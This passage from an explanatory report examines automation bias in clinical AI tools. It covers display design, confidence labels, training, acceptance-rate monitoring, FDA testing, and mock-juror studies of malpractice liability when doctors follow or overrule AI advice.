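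Doctors who assess a case before seeing the AI's advice may also benefit less from good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software's suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. A doctor who has already settled on pneumonia may dismiss a correct suggestion of a clot. The best order could therefore depend on the task. A radiologist checking a scan for one abnormality can form an opinion without help, while a doctor facing an unfamiliar illness may need suggestions to know what to look for.

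The extra time depends on how doctors would otherwise work. If a radiologist would read every scan in full anyway, hiding the AI's marks until the end, as the Swedish screening trial did, adds only a second look. If that look takes one minute, 60 scans take an extra hour. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* says that reading twice may take longer and that the effect of doing so on automation bias is theoretical.

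### Showing confidence, location and missing data

Doctors can use a confidence figure to decide which suggestions to check. In the carbohydrate experiment, one version of the software showed its confidence level whenever that level was low, but people who saw this did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. Mammography offers a more encouraging sign, as Taib's readers seem to have used low AI scores to dismiss false marks.

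Confidence figures can also discourage clinicians from checking cases where the software is confident but wrong. In a hypothetical example, an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and labels 100 cases uncertain, including 30 of the errors. The other 20 errors are among the 900 cases without that label, which clinicians may be less likely to check.

| | Errors | Caught without confidence labels | Caught with labels |
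|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled uncertain | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Labelled confident | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 26 |

With confidence labels, doctors can concentrate on 100 cases instead of 1,000, and they catch more errors in total. But they catch fewer of the errors labeled high-confidence, because they have stopped looking for them. If most of the software's errors were labeled high-confidence, the labels would do more harm than good.

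Software can also show where it found something. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and analysed five radiologists' results. The supposed AI labelled four cancers normal. Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI, 33.0% when the AI gave only a verdict, and 20.7% when it also drew a box around any suspicious area it reported.

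The cancers the AI missed had no box, so the boxes must have helped indirectly if they helped at all. The researchers suggest that radiologists saved effort on the boxed scans and searched the others more carefully. But five radiologists reading four cancers make only 20 readings, and the benefit amounts to two or three extra detections. The session with boxes also always came last, after the radiologists had read the same images three times.

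When data are missing, the software needs a different display that names what is missing. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the American Medical Association's (AMA) concern that software might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and that the doctor may be unable to verify the recommendation. A line such as "kidney test still pending" takes a second to read and lets the doctor know exactly what to look up.

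A list of the data an AI used probably also needs to name what is missing, because otherwise a doctor may have to notice the gap unaided. In the carbohydrate experiment, the screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the most important ingredient was missing from that list but visible in the photograph, and most people who were shown the suggestion immediately still followed it.

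### Training on known failures

General warnings about automation bias may help a little. Among the students Skitka studied, they reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of diagnosis in which interventions at the time of the decision worked better than teaching doctors about biases.

Training on a particular product's failures could be more useful because doctors learn where to look. A stroke team that knows its software does not check the arteries at the back of the brain has a specific reason to examine them. This training happens before the patient arrives, so it adds no time to each decision.

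However, a hospital can teach only the failures it knows about, and a software update can make the lesson outdated. An hour spent on mistakes may also make doctors think mistakes are common, so they reject good advice. Trainers could limit this by including cases the software gets right, in realistic proportions. Even then, knowing that software is fallible may not be enough to prevent automation bias, as it wasn't for Skitka's students.

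### Monitoring how often doctors accept advice

Hospitals can record how often doctors accept the software's suggestions. A sudden rise, with no change in the software or the patients, may mean that doctors have stopped checking the suggestions. Recording this takes none of the doctors' time, but the acceptance rate alone is not enough to identify automation bias.

A doctor's acceptance rate can hide automation bias. The invented doctor from the start of the report abandoned half of her right answers when the AI was wrong, and her final answer matched the AI's in 915 of 1,000 cases. An ideal doctor, who took all the good advice and kept every right answer of her own, would have matched it in 920, which is almost the same rate.

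To tell these doctors apart, a hospital has to find cases where the software was wrong and see what each doctor did. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, an audit of 2,000 cases would find about 40 errors. At five minutes per case, the audit would take an independent doctor about 167 hours. Reviewing only cases where a later test contradicted the software would take less time, but it would miss errors that no later test had revealed.

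It is also unclear who should do this work. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, Bettelheim reports, while the device makers' trade group AdvaMed opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. A developer can measure how often its software is wrong, but it needs the hospital's records to learn whether doctors followed the incorrect output.

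### Would the FDA's disclosures work at the bedside?

Much of what the FDA recommends disclosing is too long to help a doctor who has two minutes with a patient. The experiments with explanations also suggest that doctors may read a disclosure and still miss the problem. A hospital committee could use the same information better, because it can spend an afternoon on the validation results before buying the software and reject a product that nobody tested on patients like the hospital's. At the bedside, the most useful disclosures are short and concern the individual patient, such as a notice that a test result is missing.

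When software is regulated as a device, the FDA can also ask for human-factors testing, in which people like the intended users perform realistic tasks with the product. The order for Sepsis ImmunoScore, for example, requires evidence that users can operate it safely and interpret its results. Such testing can show whether doctors mistake a risk score of 20 for a 20% chance of sepsis, which a description of the algorithm cannot show.

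A test can detect automation bias only if some of the AI's advice is wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a suitable test, in which doctors assessed six simulated patients with sepsis in a mock intensive care unit. The doctors examined a mannequin, and an experimenter playing the nurse asked them to prescribe treatment for the next hour. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe, and the researchers tracked where the doctors looked.

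Small tests of this kind are better at finding confusing designs than at measuring how often doctors defer. If 15 doctors each saw one unsafe recommendation and five followed it, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The test does let the developer fix the screen before patients are at risk, but exempt software can reach the market without being tested this way.

### Liability as a reason to defer

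A doctor may follow software to protect herself in court. If she overrules a correct alert and the patient is harmed, the alert can become evidence against her.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published by Axios on 23 November 2026, reported research on this problem. The main study it covered had appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In that study, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists. The table shows the results for a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain.

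| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors saw how often its normal results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. After reading these results, a radiologist could reasonably decide to order another scan whenever the AI flags something, even if she sees nothing wrong. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, warns of this kind of defensive medicine, which can increase costs and patients' anxiety.

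Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment offers slight evidence that radiologists already respond this way. They ordered follow-up for 86.0% of the healthy patients whom the AI had wrongly flagged when they believed the hospital would keep the AI's result on file, and for 80.5% when they believed it would delete the result. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about two of 40 readings. Deleting the results would also destroy records that a hospital needs to investigate mistakes.

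Having radiologists read a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result may ease the legal pressure on them. In one experiment, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (nearly 75%) found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it before and after seeing the flag. *Nature Health* published the experiment on 10 March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

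The second figure is close to the 56% in the earlier study's version without AI, although the two experiments had different participants. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the result shows that reading twice protects the doctor from blame but doesn't show any benefit to the patient. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses an abnormality.

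The pressure extends to treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated an experiment from Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) and extended it to Germany. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after a doctor gave her either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings from 1,202 US adults.

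| Dose the doctor gave | The AI recommended it | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the reasonableness rating of either dose by about 0.4 points, a small difference. German courts rely on physicians as experts, and among 248 German physicians, the AI's support made a significant difference only for the nonstandard dose.

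*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors, has warned that doctors could face claims for rejecting an AI's good advice or for following its bad advice. In an Alabama case that Bettelheim describes, the developer of heart-screening software escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors.

In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product harms a patient despite proper use. Its policy also covers doctors who decline the software's advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Without that second protection, the laws could worsen automation bias, because following the software would become legally safer than overruling it. A more modest step would be to tell jurors the software's error rate. Bettelheim reports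 that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they had that information.

### What could work under a real deadline

A doctor with 20 seconds to decide cannot read a 189-word explanation or pause for 30 seconds. The most practical remedies for urgent decisions therefore come before the decision. Training can teach the team where the software fails, and the hospital can reject a product that makes too many errors. Monitoring can also reveal a problem, but only after it has affected the first patients.

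A one-line warning about a missing result is short enough to help when a clinician is making a decision. The clinician may also have time to look quickly at the scan before the AI's answer appears, particularly if the software needs a minute to analyse the image. In the time-pressure experiment described earlier, over-reliance increased when the advice came first, but only if people were in a hurry. The order may therefore matter most in an emergency, although nobody in that experiment was treating a patient.

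Clinicians can also act on an alert at once but check it before taking a step that is hard to reverse. After a stroke alert, the team can come to the hospital while a radiologist checks for a blockage, before anyone threads a catheter into the patient's brain. After a sepsis alert, a doctor can give the first dose of antibiotics and review the diagnosis an hour later. This keeps most of the benefit of a fast, correct alert but leads to some unnecessary call-outs and doses. Starting treatment can also make a diagnosis look settled, so the hospital should name someone to do the later check.
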